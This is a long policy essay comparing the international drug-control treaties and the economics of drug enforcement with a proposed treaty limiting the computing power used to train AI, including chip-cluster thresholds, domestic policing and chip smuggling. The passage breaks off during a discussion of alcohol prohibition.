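# Drug-control treaties, domestic policing and the prospect of a black market in AI computing

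## What the drug treaties require, and what a limit on AI computing would require

Under the international drug-control treaties, governments promise one another to limit certain drugs, including morphine, heroin and cocaine, to medical and scientific use. Each government must then stop people within its borders from growing, making or selling those drugs for any other purpose, even though the trade pays them well. National customs officers, detectives and courts do this work, as there is no international police force to do it.

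Some researchers who believe that advanced AI could end in human extinction have proposed a treaty with a similar division of labour. Governments would agree on a compute limit, a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system or hold outside monitored sites, and each would enforce it at home against people who stand to gain by breaking it. A ban on anything that people will pay for creates a risk of a black market, meaning illegal trade in a good or illegal use of it. Governments have long tried to suppress such a market together under the drug treaties. What their record implies for AI depends in part on how similar the two sets of duties are.

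### The drug conventions

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) is the central treaty in the drug-control system. It replaced a series of earlier agreements. The legal scholar Neil Boister counts nine between 1912 and 1953 in his short history for the United Nations, also titled *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*. Most of them dealt with licit supply, the production and trade that a treaty permits, such as morphine for hospitals. Governments licensed manufacturers, kept records, and let a shipment leave only once the importing country had certified a medical or scientific need. The aim was to prevent diversion, the movement of legally made goods into illegal hands. Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma (2011) write in *Fifty Years of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* that diversion was then the main source of illegal drugs, and that the import certificates introduced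 in 1925 had a limited effect because some of the traffic and manufacture moved to countries that had not signed. A 1936 treaty made trafficking an international crime, but only thirteen states signed and ratified it.

Work on a single drug treaty began in 1948. The drafters kept a principle from the older treaties that lawyers call indirect control, under which international bodies supervise governments and governments deal with individuals. The third draft would have gone further by allowing an international body to prohibit especially dangerous drugs even for medical use, and to impose compulsory embargoes on states that broke certain rules. Delegates from 73 states met in New York in early 1961 and dropped both ideas, because many governments saw them as intrusions on their sovereignty. The United States had started the project and thought the result too weak. In late 1962 it cast the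 only vote against a UN Economic and Social Council resolution in favour of the treaty, Boister reports. The Convention came into force in December 1964, after forty states had ratified it.

The Convention sorts more than a hundred substances into four lists, or schedules. Schedule I, which includes opium, coca leaf, morphine and heroin, carries the full set of controls. Schedule II carries the same controls apart from two rules on retail sale, and Schedule III covers medicines that contain a listed drug in a form hard to abuse or extract. Schedule IV lists the drugs from Schedule I that the parties consider especially dangerous. A government must ban these for everything except research if it judges that a ban is the best way to protect public health in its own country. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body made up of member states, can add a substance on the advice of the World Health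 Organization without reopening the treaty.

Articles 4 and 35 are among the articles that bear most directly on the police. Article 4 sets out the general duty to pass the laws and set up the administration needed to carry out the treaty at home, cooperate with other states, and limit the production, trade, use and possession of the listed drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". Article 35 requires each party to coordinate its action against the illegal traffic at the national level, for which it "may usefully designate" an agency, and to help other parties in their campaigns. It sets no minimum budget, staff or result.

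Article 36 requires each party to make it a punishable offence to intentionally cultivate, manufacture, possess, sell, transport, import or export drugs in breach of the treaty. Serious offences must carry adequate punishment, "particularly by imprisonment". Conspiracy and the financing of an offence must also be punishable. If a state finds a serious offender on its territory and will not extradite him, it must prosecute him unless another state has already done so.

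The Convention binds states and does not apply directly to smugglers. Article 36 requires states to legislate, but it sets no prison terms or drug quantities, and its last paragraph leaves it to each party's domestic law to define, prosecute and punish the offences. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of national law at once, but even there this one gives judges no sentence to impose. A trafficker therefore faces no penalty under the treaty until a national parliament passes a statute, and little risk of one until the authorities enforce that statute.

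Governments also have considerable freedom in the laws they pass. Article 36 makes each party's duty "subject to its constitutional limitations", and Article 35 opens similarly. A party may refuse to extradite someone if it considers the offence minor. *The UN Drug Control Conventions*, a primer by the Transnational Institute, a research group that favours reform of the treaties, points out that none of the conventions requires a state to make drug use itself a crime. It also argues that Article 36, which its drafters originally titled "Measures against illicit traffickers", need not cover possession of a small amount for personal use. This reading is more open to dispute, because the article names possession without any such exception. Still, many parties have softened their laws on personal possession or told their police to ignore it.

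Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma regard the penal duties, along with the new controls on plant cultivation, as the Convention's real break with the past. Boister stresses how much the New York conference diluted the penal duties to suit different legal systems. Both can be right, because the Convention created a widely accepted duty to punish traffickers but let each state decide how vigorously to do so.

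Two later treaties widened the system. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971) brought amphetamines, barbiturates, LSD and other mostly synthetic drugs under a looser version of the same controls. The Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances (1988) strengthened the duty to criminalise every stage of the illegal trade and added controls on the chemicals that traffickers use to make drugs.

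### Why training an AI system takes so many chips

Large AI systems consist of billions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using enormous quantities of data, until the system performs well. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in the summer of 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

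Ordinary processors are far too slow for this. An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI systems. It does many multiplications at once and draws its data from very fast memory placed beside it. Nvidia's H100, one of the best known, can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used to compare chips. Because chips differ in speed, people who write rules about them convert each one into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

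A single H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Developers therefore split the job among thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results constantly over fast cables and so normally sit together in one building. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and each chip draws about 700 watts. These facts help a regulator a lot, because large-scale training needs equipment that is expensive, specialised and bulky in large quantities, and few private individuals happen to own much of it.

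### A draft treaty on AI training

Those figures come from the fullest proposal for a compute limit, a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 with a commentary on each article. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's leaders expect that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, open to all states, that halts progress toward superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades.

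The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the facility. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft would also ban further training of more than 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Developers were already exceeding the 10^24 ceiling, and DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure on purpose, because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and they call their numbers best guesses that negotiators should revise.

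A second rule concerns the hardware. No one could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100e outside a facility that the government has declared and international inspectors can monitor. Owners would keep title to their chips and could go on using them for permitted work, such as running existing models, though the owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely. The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues worked out how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold, assuming that the chips run at a realistic pace, and by what date after the treaty's start the authorities should have found them:

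| Cluster size | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could thus cross the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited one. The last column is hard to reconcile with the draft's legal text, which gives each country 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The column's two-year estimate seems a more realistic guide to what police could achieve with the smallest clusters.

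Limits on hardware alone would not work for long, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. This is its most unusual demand on police, who would have to watch for banned research that may leave little trace beyond a few people's notes and code.

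### Which duties would fall to domestic police

Governments would have to write the agreement into their own law, as parties to the Single Convention must. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents. Congress passed an implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Under the draft, each state must forbid and prevent banned training by anyone within its jurisdiction, find the chip clusters on its territory, and make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales to prevent anyone from secretly assembling a new cluster. It must also create or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and imposes penalties heavy enough to deter banned research. The article on penalties requires states to enact or amend statutes as needed and, unlike Article 36 of the Single Convention,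 makes no exception for constitutional limits.

The draft's appendix on locating chips recommends methods that would be familiar to a drug squad. Owners would have to report their clusters. Investigators would go through manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, inspect suspicious buildings, pay for information or chips where that helps, pose as buyers and sellers in sting operations, and watch the repair shops and smuggling networks through which chips already change hands.

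At large sites the draft departs sharply from indirect control, because foreign inspectors would work inside them. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand by the coalition's executive council, and other states could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities that were building superintelligence. The drug conventions have nothing comparable, and the board that oversees them can at most recommend an embargo. Much of this would be less effective against small clusters, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that satellites and electricity data readily reveal a site of 10,000 H100e, that satellites are of some help at 1,000, and that neither is of use at 100. At that size, enforcement would rely mostly on paperwork, informers and undercover work, along with offers to buy or house the chips. Foreign inspectors could contribute intelligence but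 could hardly run stings in another country. Policing small clusters is therefore the part of the proposal that most resembles drug enforcement and depends most on the quality of each state's police.

### The nearest prohibition in force

No treaty limiting AI computing exists, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one was absent when they wrote. The closest measures in force are American export controls. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to sell China the most capable AI chips and equipment for making them. The US government has revised the rules several times since, and they have come to affect dozens of countries.

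These controls only partly resemble a compute limit. They restrict who may buy chips, but an American company may own as many as it can afford and train whatever it likes with them. The United States also imposed them alone. China made no promise to Washington comparable to Articles 35 and 36, so its police have no duty to help enforce the American rules, and officials in countries along the smuggling routes have differing reasons to cooperate. Evidence from chip smuggling therefore shows how well sellers get round a ban that the buyers' government never accepted. A treaty that included China might work better, or the two sides might just end up arguing about how hard each was trying to enforce it.

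People draw different lessons from drug control. One view is that policing fails because a ban raises the price of a good until someone is always willing to supply it. Another is that policing shrinks a trade even when most sellers escape arrest, because it makes the good more expensive and harder to get. A third is that the outcome depends on control of the source, because governments can hold down a trade that relies on a few legal producers but struggle once clandestine manufacture (making the good illegally, with no legal producer involved) becomes easy.

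## The view that profit defeats the police

In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, the American economists Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) worked out much of the reasoning behind the most pessimistic view of the drug war. They asked what happens when a government bans a product and punishes the sellers it catches. They noted that every American president since Richard Nixon had sent police, soldiers and intelligence agencies against the drug trade, and that none had claimed victory. Economists comparing bans with taxes had mostly ignored the cost of enforcing either one, though Becker and colleagues counted Jeffrey Miron's book *Drug War Crimes* (2004) among the few exceptions.

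### How punishing sellers can enrich the trade

Their model starts with many competing sellers, each able to produce and deliver the drug at the same constant cost per unit. While the drug is legal, competition holds its price at that cost, c. Under a ban, sellers also spend an amount A on staying hidden, which includes the expense of doing business without courts to enforce contracts. The police catch a fraction p of the trade, confiscate the goods and impose a punishment worth F in money per unit. The units that get through must pay for the ones that do not, so the price settles at

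P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

where θ = p/(1 − p), the odds of capture.

In an invented example, a dose costs $10 to supply legally, smugglers spend another $10 hiding it, the police catch one seller in five, and the punishment is as bad as losing $60. The odds of capture are then 0.25 and the price is 20 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 60 = $40. Of the $30 increase over the legal cost, $10 pays for concealment and $20 is the risk premium, which compensates sellers for the chance of prison, seizure and violence. Sellers still only break even on average, because four out of five make $20 each and the fifth loses $80.

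If the government doubles the punishment and sellers take no further precautions, the price rises to $55. The average seller is no better off, but each one who escapes now makes $35. Becker and colleagues trace much of the corruption and violence around drugs to these larger profits, which give sellers who escape the money to bribe officials and a reason to kill policemen and rivals.

What buyers do about the higher price depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If it is −0.5 at every price, doubling the price multiplies the quantity by 2^−0.5, or about 0.71. Buyers take 29% less of the drug and spend 41% more on it. For other elasticities the result of a doubled price is as follows:

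| Elasticity of demand | Quantity bought | Buyers' total spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | down 16% | up 68% |
| −0.5 | down 29% | up 41% |
| −1 | down 50% | unchanged |
| −1.5 | down 65% | down 29% |

Becker and colleagues thought no estimate of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs was reliable, because good data on prices and quantities are scarce. The estimates they had varied widely but centred on about −0.5, and a few were larger in magnitude. They also cited a theory of addiction in which people respond more to a price change in the long run than at first, so the long-run elasticity could be larger.

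If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, the hypothetical ban above would halve consumption and double what buyers spend. In a competitive trade, all of that money covers sellers' costs, so resources are "actually drawn into the drug business as enforcement reduces drug consumption".

Enforcement does reduce drug use in the model, so this conclusion is weaker than the slogan that prohibition does not work. Becker and colleagues argue that the reduction usually costs more than it is worth. With an elasticity of −0.5, and even if policing were free, a drug war is worthwhile only when the harm that drug use does to others is more than twice its value to the users. They would prefer governments to legalise drugs and tax them heavily. The police would then only have to make underground production more expensive than paying the tax, and the final price could be higher than any sensible drug war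 would produce.

Neither part of that argument applies easily to a compute limit. People who want a limit because they fear extinction rate the harm so high that it would pass any such test, and a tax would let the richest developer go ahead. The point about money does apply. If buyers of forbidden computing care little about its price, stricter policing will leave smugglers with more money to spend on evasion.

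The result assumes that sellers compete and that supply can expand at constant cost. A monopolist would raise the price until buyers became sensitive to it, so Becker and colleagues take the figure of −0.5 as evidence against a single all-powerful cartel. The basic case also assumes that the government punishes sellers but not users. The comparison with a tax assumes that making a drug illegal does not itself deter many people from using it, though Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on this is unclear.

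Sellers are also identical in the basic model, but not in reality. When the United States banned alcohol, most legal brewers and distillers left the business, and firms that were better at evading or bribing the police took over. A ban on large AI training runs would probably also favor people with those skills, who might not be the best engineers.

### When the trade moves

The model leaves out geography, which is central to much of the case against drug policing. Critics say that suppressing a trade in one place makes it reappear in another place or form, which they call displacement or, often, the balloon effect. The textbook example is coca, the plant that cocaine comes from. During the 1990s farmers in Peru and Bolivia grew far less of it, farmers in Colombia grew far more, and the total for the three countries ended the decade about where it began. Colombia still has a large influence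 on the market. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported a jump in cocaine output for 2023 and gave more coca growing in Colombia as a main reason, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Smuggling routes can move faster than crops. In 2024 customs officers seized much less cocaine at Antwerp and Rotterdam and more at many smaller ports, according to UNODC's *Cocaine seizures in focus*. Chloé Carpentier, UNODC's head of drug research, told a UN meeting that traffickers had shifted to smaller ports in France, Portugal and Spain, where the risk of interdiction may be lower (United Nations 2026). Moeller, Haugen and Liem recount in *Are the data good enough* that some years earlier the traffic had moved the other way, from southern ports to northwestern ones.

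Seizures at Antwerp may also have fallen because officers in South America were intercepting more containers bound for the big European ports. The *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026), from the organised-crime research group GI-TOC, gives reason to doubt that this hurt the trade much. Traffickers were spreading their risk over smaller shipments, and wholesale prices in Belgium and the Netherlands kept falling, whereas a shortage would have pushed them up.

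Opium is a harder case for the critics. Afghanistan produced more than 6,000 tonnes in 2022. The Taliban government then enforced a ban on growing it, and the next year's crop was 95% smaller. Myanmar's output rose from 420 tonnes in 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2025, but that gain was only about a tenth of Afghanistan's loss. UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026) reports that Myanmar, Laos and Mexico together have not filled the gap. Carpentier expected Afghan stocks to last until the end of 2026 and a major shortage to follow in 2027, so users have yet to feel the full effect.

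Displacement can also move users from one drug to another. Factories in Syria used to make most of the Captagon, an amphetamine pill, that people took in the Gulf states. After the government fell in late 2024, the new authorities dismantled large laboratories, and Carpentier described methamphetamine becoming more entrenched in the region, with some users possibly switching to it. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), from a network of groups that favour drug-law reform, treats such adaptation as the normal response of drug markets to policing. That seems right for smuggling routes but too strong for crops. A smuggler can change ports within months, while replacing Afghanistan's opium requires land, farmers and a government that will not or cannot stop them.

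### Why bans may favour stronger drugs

The cost of a smuggler's risk depends mostly on the size of the package, so a ban works like a tax on bulk. Suppose risk adds $10,000 to the cost of moving a kilogram of any drug. If a kilogram of heroin makes 20,000 doses, risk adds 50 cents to each. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is about fifty times as strong by weight, so a kilogram makes a million doses and risk adds one cent to each. If the police double the risk, a heroin dose goes up by another 50 cents and a fentanyl dose by only another cent, so tougher enforcement increases the stronger product's advantage.

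The market has moved as this reasoning predicts. The Cyprus Mail (2026) quotes UNODC as writing that fentanyl has largely displaced heroin in North America. In 2024 the number of new synthetic opioids that authorities identified rose by around 10% in North America, more than 80% in Europe and 150% in Oceania. UNODC thinks these drugs could be filling some of the gap that Afghan heroin left.

UNODC does not attribute fentanyl's replacement of heroin to the police, however, and other causes are plausible. Carpentier traced the North American opioid crisis to drug companies' aggressive marketing and to doctors who prescribed too many painkillers, which left many people dependent on opioids before fentanyl took over. Fentanyl also needs no poppy fields and might have undercut heroin under any level of enforcement. The theory also fits poorly with the timing in Europe, where nitazenes, a family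 of synthetic opioids, have killed hundreds of people since the end of 2022. At that time the Afghan harvest had not yet collapsed and plenty of heroin remained in stock. A ban probably does push sellers towards compact drugs, but how much of the shift it explains is unknown.

### The record on cocaine

Cocaine is the strongest evidence for the pessimists, because police forces on several continents have pursued it for decades and the trade has never been bigger. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*, part of its World Drug Report for 2026, estimates 2024 output at 4,100 tons, with a range of 3,800 to 4,700. That is more than four times the output of 2014. Farmers planted a record 385,100 hectares of coca, almost three times as much as in 2014, although growth in the planted area slowed from 35% in 2021 to 2% in 2024. Higher yields per hectare account for the rest of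 the increase in output. Some of the increase may come from changes in how output is estimated, since UNODC attributed part of the 2023 jump to updated yield figures.

The police seized more as well. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* describes record seizures in 2024, long-run growth of about 14% a year, and a correlation of 0.95 between output and seizures since 2005. In 2023 authorities worldwide seized 2,275 tons, against an estimated output of 3,708 tons. Comparing these figures directly would overstate the share seized, because UNODC counts output as pure cocaine and smugglers dilute much of theirs. At the average wholesale purity of 69%, the seizures contained about 1,570 tons of pure cocaine, roughly two-fifths of output. Few customs services seize as large a share of any other contraband. Even so, UNODC's *Global cocaine market* suggests that the amount left for users could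 have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024.

Cocaine prices have fallen, the opposite of what the police want. A wholesale kilogram in Belgium and the Netherlands cost about €15,000 to €16,000 in 2025, down from the mid-€20,000s or more in earlier years. Price alone understates the fall when purity is rising. According to UNODC's *Cocaine purities*, average retail purity rose from 43.5% in 2010 to 59.4% in 2024, so a buyer who paid the same for a gram at both dates would have paid 27% less per gram of pure cocaine. Wholesale purity in Europe averaged 67% in 2024, so a pure kilogram at the Dutch and Belgian ports would cost about €22,000 to €24,000. If purity there has held steady since 2023, the price of a pure kilogram has fallen by more than a third.

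The rise in purity is poor evidence for the potency argument, since UNODC links it to the growth in production. When cocaine is plentiful, dealers have less reason to cut it. The fall in price is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which policing hurts sellers but raises the price the survivors receive. Sellers' costs must have dropped, either because growing and processing coca got cheaper or because evading the police did. In either case, enforcement did not keep pace with the trade.

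Governments have arrested many people for drug offences. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 5.9 million people came into formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, and that courts convicted around 2.2 million. About two thirds of the 5.9 million were accused of using or possessing drugs. If Becker and colleagues are right that raising suppliers' costs is what cuts consumption, much of this effort went into policing users when it should have gone into policing suppliers.

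### The price gap for chips

Trade economists apply similar reasoning to the American rules on selling AI chips to China. The larger the price difference a barrier creates, the more smugglers can afford to spend on getting past it. If buyers in China will pay double the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a server with eight of them carries a margin of about $250,000, enough to pay for false paperwork, a shell company in a third country and many bribes. The resale premium, the percentage by which a chip's black-market price exceeds its legal price, is then 100%. If tighter policing raised the premium to 200%, the budget for evasion would double.

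People who reason this way tend to prefer duties to bans, since buyers who can pay a duty and buy legally have less need of smugglers. The effect depends on the size of the duty and the volume of legal sales. A 25% duty on a small quota of chips would do little if buyers beyond the quota still had to pay three times the normal price. This remedy would hardly work for an international compute limit, which is meant to stop certain training runs no matter who is paying.

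The price gap is substantial, but it is an ambiguous sign of how well the police are doing. In the model of Becker and colleagues, competition among sellers drives the illegal price down to the cost of supplying the good illegally, including punishment. If smuggling chips were easy, smugglers would undercut one another until the resale premium nearly vanished. A premium of 100% therefore means that evasion is profitable for those who succeed, but also difficult enough to keep rivals from competing the profit away. Only the number of chips that get through can show which matters more.

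Displacement is also harder with advanced AI chips than with drugs. Coca can grow on a new hillside, but very few companies can make the chips, so a smuggler who loses one route must find another to the same suppliers.

### Stronger drugs and thriftier AI

Some commentators extend the potency argument to AI. They expect a limit on chips to have the effect that prohibition had on cannabis, which growers bred to be much stronger when every plant was a risk. Developers without large clusters would look for methods that need fewer chips, until the banned work could be done in a basement. In the stronger version of the claim, today's leading companies neglect such methods because they can buy more hardware, and a ban would push their best people to develop them.

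But developers already pursue those savings in computation for commercial reasons, even without a ban, which is why Scher and colleagues limit research in their draft treaty. A company that halves the computation a job needs can train a better system on the same chips or serve its customers more cheaply. The saving grows with the number of chips, so the companies with the most chips have the most to gain.

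A ban could still speed up research into more efficient methods, because people who cannot buy more chips can only improve by using them better. But it would also take away much of what that research depends on, including the computing needed to test whether a new method holds up at scale, the published work of legal laboratories, and billions from investors, who would not fund a crime. Drug makers faced no comparable obstacle with fentanyl, which already existed as a hospital anaesthetic. Nobody has yet invented the AI equivalent, a method that reaches dangerous ability on a handful of chips, and a ban might well delay its discovery.

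So the drug record gives little reason to think that a compute limit would make AI more efficient faster than the market already does. But even the current pace of efficiency gains would weaken a fixed limit each year, as developers learn to do more with the same amount of compute.

### What rising output cannot show

The best objection to the pessimists is that they compare the drug trade with its past size instead of the size it would be without the police. The hypothetical ban quadrupled a drug's price and halved consumption. If demand then doubled over the next twenty years, because people grew richer or the drug became fashionable, consumption would return to its level before the ban. Anyone comparing the two dates would conclude that the police had achieved nothing, although without them people would be using twice as much.

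Output is a particularly bad measure, because interdiction itself can raise it. If the police seize two of every five kilograms, traffickers have to produce five for every three they sell. The number of users is a better guide, and it has grown more slowly. Dawn's report of the UNODC figures gives 17 million cocaine users in 2013 and 25 million in 2023, an increase of less than half, while output quadrupled. Heavier use or errors in the estimates may explain some of the difference, but the difference is too large to ignore.

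Seizure figures do not settle the matter either. In *Four takeaways from this year's World Drug Report* (2026), the campaign group Transform calls rising seizures "measures of failure" that reflect a growing market. UNODC was once more hopeful. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, its report on the data for 2021 said that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained supply to some extent. The 2026 edition said only that seizures had "broadly kept pace" with production. The close correlation between seizures and output fits both accounts, because police who seized a steady share of the drugs would produce that correlation whether or not they were also restraining the trade.

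Falling prices are evidence against the effectiveness of policing, because stronger demand alone would have pushed prices up. They suggest that enforcement has been adding less to the cost of each kilogram, or at least that other costs fell faster than the cost of enforcement grew. But they cannot show that enforcement adds little. That would require knowing what cocaine would cost if it were legal, and Becker and colleagues never doubted that it would be cheaper and that people would use more of it.

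## The view that imperfect policing still shrinks the trade

Some scholars accept most of the pessimists' facts but still think drug bans achieve a great deal. The best known are the American drug-policy specialists Peter Reuter, Mark Kleiman and Jonathan Caulkins. They grant that new dealers replace the ones who go to prison, and that police in democracies have not managed to shut down an established mass market. But they compare the drug trade with the one that would exist if companies could sell cocaine the way they sell sugar. By that comparison, a ban can make the trade much smaller without ending it, because it makes the product far more expensive and harder to find.

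### How risk becomes part of the price

Reuter and Kleiman set out the argument in a 1986 essay, "Risks and Prices". Caulkins and Reuter (2010) reexamined it in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* and kept its core.

The argument rests on the risk premium, which Becker and colleagues later included in their formula. Dealers charge more to make up for the drugs they lose to the police and the danger they face, much as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places.

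Caulkins and Reuter also tried to measure each cost. They divided up the retail price of cocaine in the United States in 1990 as follows:

| What the retail price paid for | Share |
|---|---|
| The drug itself, at the wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing it | 12% |
| Retail sellers' time | 13% |
| Labour higher up the chain | about 3% |
| Drugs and assets lost to seizure | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
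| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2% |
| The risk of prison | 24% |
| The risk of violence | 33% |

The risks of prison, violence and seizure account for about two thirds of the price of cocaine. Almost all of the cost of importing it is also payment for risk. A courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal product from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smuggling a kilogram of cocaine added about $13,500 to its price. The ban also raises the cost of labour. Dealers dilute and pack the drug by hand because a machine, though much cheaper, would be a fixed target for the police.

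The largest share compensates dealers for the danger from other criminals. A robbed dealer cannot call the police, so he faces this danger as soon as the trade is illegal, even if few officers are looking for him. This is one reason to expect that a ban with modest policing would achieve most of what a ban can. But this share is also the least reliable figure in the table, because it comes from a study of Washington, D.C., in the late 1980s, when the market was near its peak and had attracted many violent young men.

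The breakdown also overstates the ban's effect. A legal cocaine industry would have to pay for warehouses, trucks and shops, as well as taxes that dealers evade. If a ban nonetheless multiplies the price by ten, and demand responds as weakly as Becker and colleagues assumed (an elasticity of −0.5), people use about a third as much as they would in a legal market. This is an extrapolation, because economists have not observed how much cocaine people buy at a tenth of its present price.

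### From the farm to the street

Caulkins and Reuter trace the price of a kilogram of cocaine from the grower to the American user, adjusted for purity, with figures published in 2009:

| Stage | Price per pure kilogram | Share of the retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Farm in Colombia | $800 | under 1% |
| Export from Colombia | $2,400 | 2% |
| Wholesale by the kilogram, Los Angeles | $19,000 | 16% |
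| Wholesale by the ounce, Los Angeles | $27,000 | 22% |
| Retail, United States | $122,000 | 100% |

Most of the price increase comes at the bottom of the chain because a street dealer spreads his risk over very little cocaine, although the big fortunes belong to people near the top. In a hypothetical example from Caulkins and Reuter, a smuggler wants $5 million a year for his risks and moves 500 kilograms, which comes to $10 a gram. A street dealer wants only $50,000 but sells half a kilogram a year, so his risk adds $100 a gram.

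This explains why seizures near the source barely move the retail price. If the Colombian police seized half the cocaine at the port, exporters would have to buy two kilograms to ship one. The extra kilogram would cost $2,400 and add about 2% to the American retail price. Caulkins and Reuter note that the prices of coca leaf in Peru and opium in Afghanistan have swung wildly with little visible effect on what users pay in Los Angeles or London. The low cost of replacing seized cocaine also helps explain how the police could seize about two fifths of the world's supply in 2023 while its price kept falling.

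The calculation assumes that a dollar of extra cost at the port adds roughly a dollar to the street price. Some researchers think the street price instead rises by the same percentage as the price at the port. Caulkins and Reuter compare the two assumptions with a kilogram of heroin that costs $50,000 at the border in El Paso and sells for $500,000 in Chicago. If better interdiction raises the border price to $75,000, the Chicago price rises 5%, to about $525,000, under the first assumption and 50%, to $750,000, under the second. Proportional increases are plausible because some costs, such as theft by employees, depend on the drug's value rather than its weight.

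American wholesale and retail cocaine prices moved in proportion in the 1980s and early 1990s. But both were falling for most of that time, and a common cause could have pushed them down together. Caulkins and Reuter regard the question as open. They also observe that American cocaine prices have followed American heroin prices more closely than European cocaine prices, which suggests that conditions in the country where people use the drug matter most. In an assessment of Reuter's career, Aziani (2026) writes that his findings on seizures were pivotal in moving money away from interdiction.

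### What longer prison terms added

If risk sets the price of drugs, more imprisonment should raise it. *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders* (Kuziemko and Levitt, 2004) reports that the number of people locked up for drug offences in the United States rose 15-fold between 1980 and 2000. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Yet the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity, was only a quarter as high.

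Caulkins and Reuter offer several explanations, including Kleiman's idea of enforcement swamping. If a market grows tenfold while police resources grow fivefold, the risk for each kilogram falls by half. This could explain falling prices in the early 1980s, when cocaine was spreading fast, but not in the 1990s, when the market was probably shrinking. Dealers may also have become less violent as they aged, which would have reduced the largest part of the price. And they may respond slowly to longer sentences, because a dealer who is underpaid for his risks still makes a cash profit and may not notice the problem until he is arrested. Each explanation is reasonable, but data to test them are scarce, and a theory that can account for falling prices in so many ways is hard to refute.

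Kuziemko and Levitt estimated cocaine prices for each city and year from a federal database of drug evidence, so that they could separate the effect of punishment from other influences. They concluded that tougher punishment since 1985 had made cocaine 5% to 15% more expensive than it would otherwise have been. Their 2001 working paper had put the increase at 10% to 15% and the resulting fall in cocaine use at up to 20%. The 20% estimate depends on buyers being quite sensitive to price. With a price elasticity of −0.5, a 15% price increase would cut use by only about 7%.

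In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (2014), Reuter and Harold Pollack reviewed the research and concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but that there was little evidence that more arrests, prison or seizures raise them further. They added that the studies were few and all had serious problems, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Caulkins and Reuter supported cutting the number of American drug prisoners from 500,000 to 250,000 and expected this to do little harm.

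Caulkins and Reuter think strong policing could be worth the money in one situation, when few people sell a drug. Even a small police effort then puts each seller at serious risk, and buyers have trouble finding sellers. In most models of drug markets, a market that reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size goes on growing by itself. Bans may have stopped PCP, GHB and ketamine from getting that far, or those drugs may have appealed to fewer people. Caulkins and Reuter say they cannot tell which. Once a mass market exists, reversing it is much harder. The last clear national example of a reversal they could find was Communist China's suppression of opium in the 1950s, which relied on a degree of coercion that they thought incompatible with democracy.

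### Alcohol prohibition as a measured case

Cocaine has been illegal for so long that economists have no recent legal market to compare it with. American alcohol is a better test, because people could buy it legally both before and after the national ban, which ran from January 1920 to December 1933. But bootleggers did not report their sales, which makes it hard to measure how much people drank during the ban.

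In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, the economists Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, which officials kept collecting, to estimate how much people drank. Heavy drinking affects all of these. If drunkenness arrests and deaths from drink rose and fell with alcohol sales when alcohol was legal, they can also indicate roughly how much people drank when it was banned.

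Miron and Zwiebel found that drinking fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of the ban, then rose to between 60% and 70% of that level over the next several years. Drinking was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and it took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

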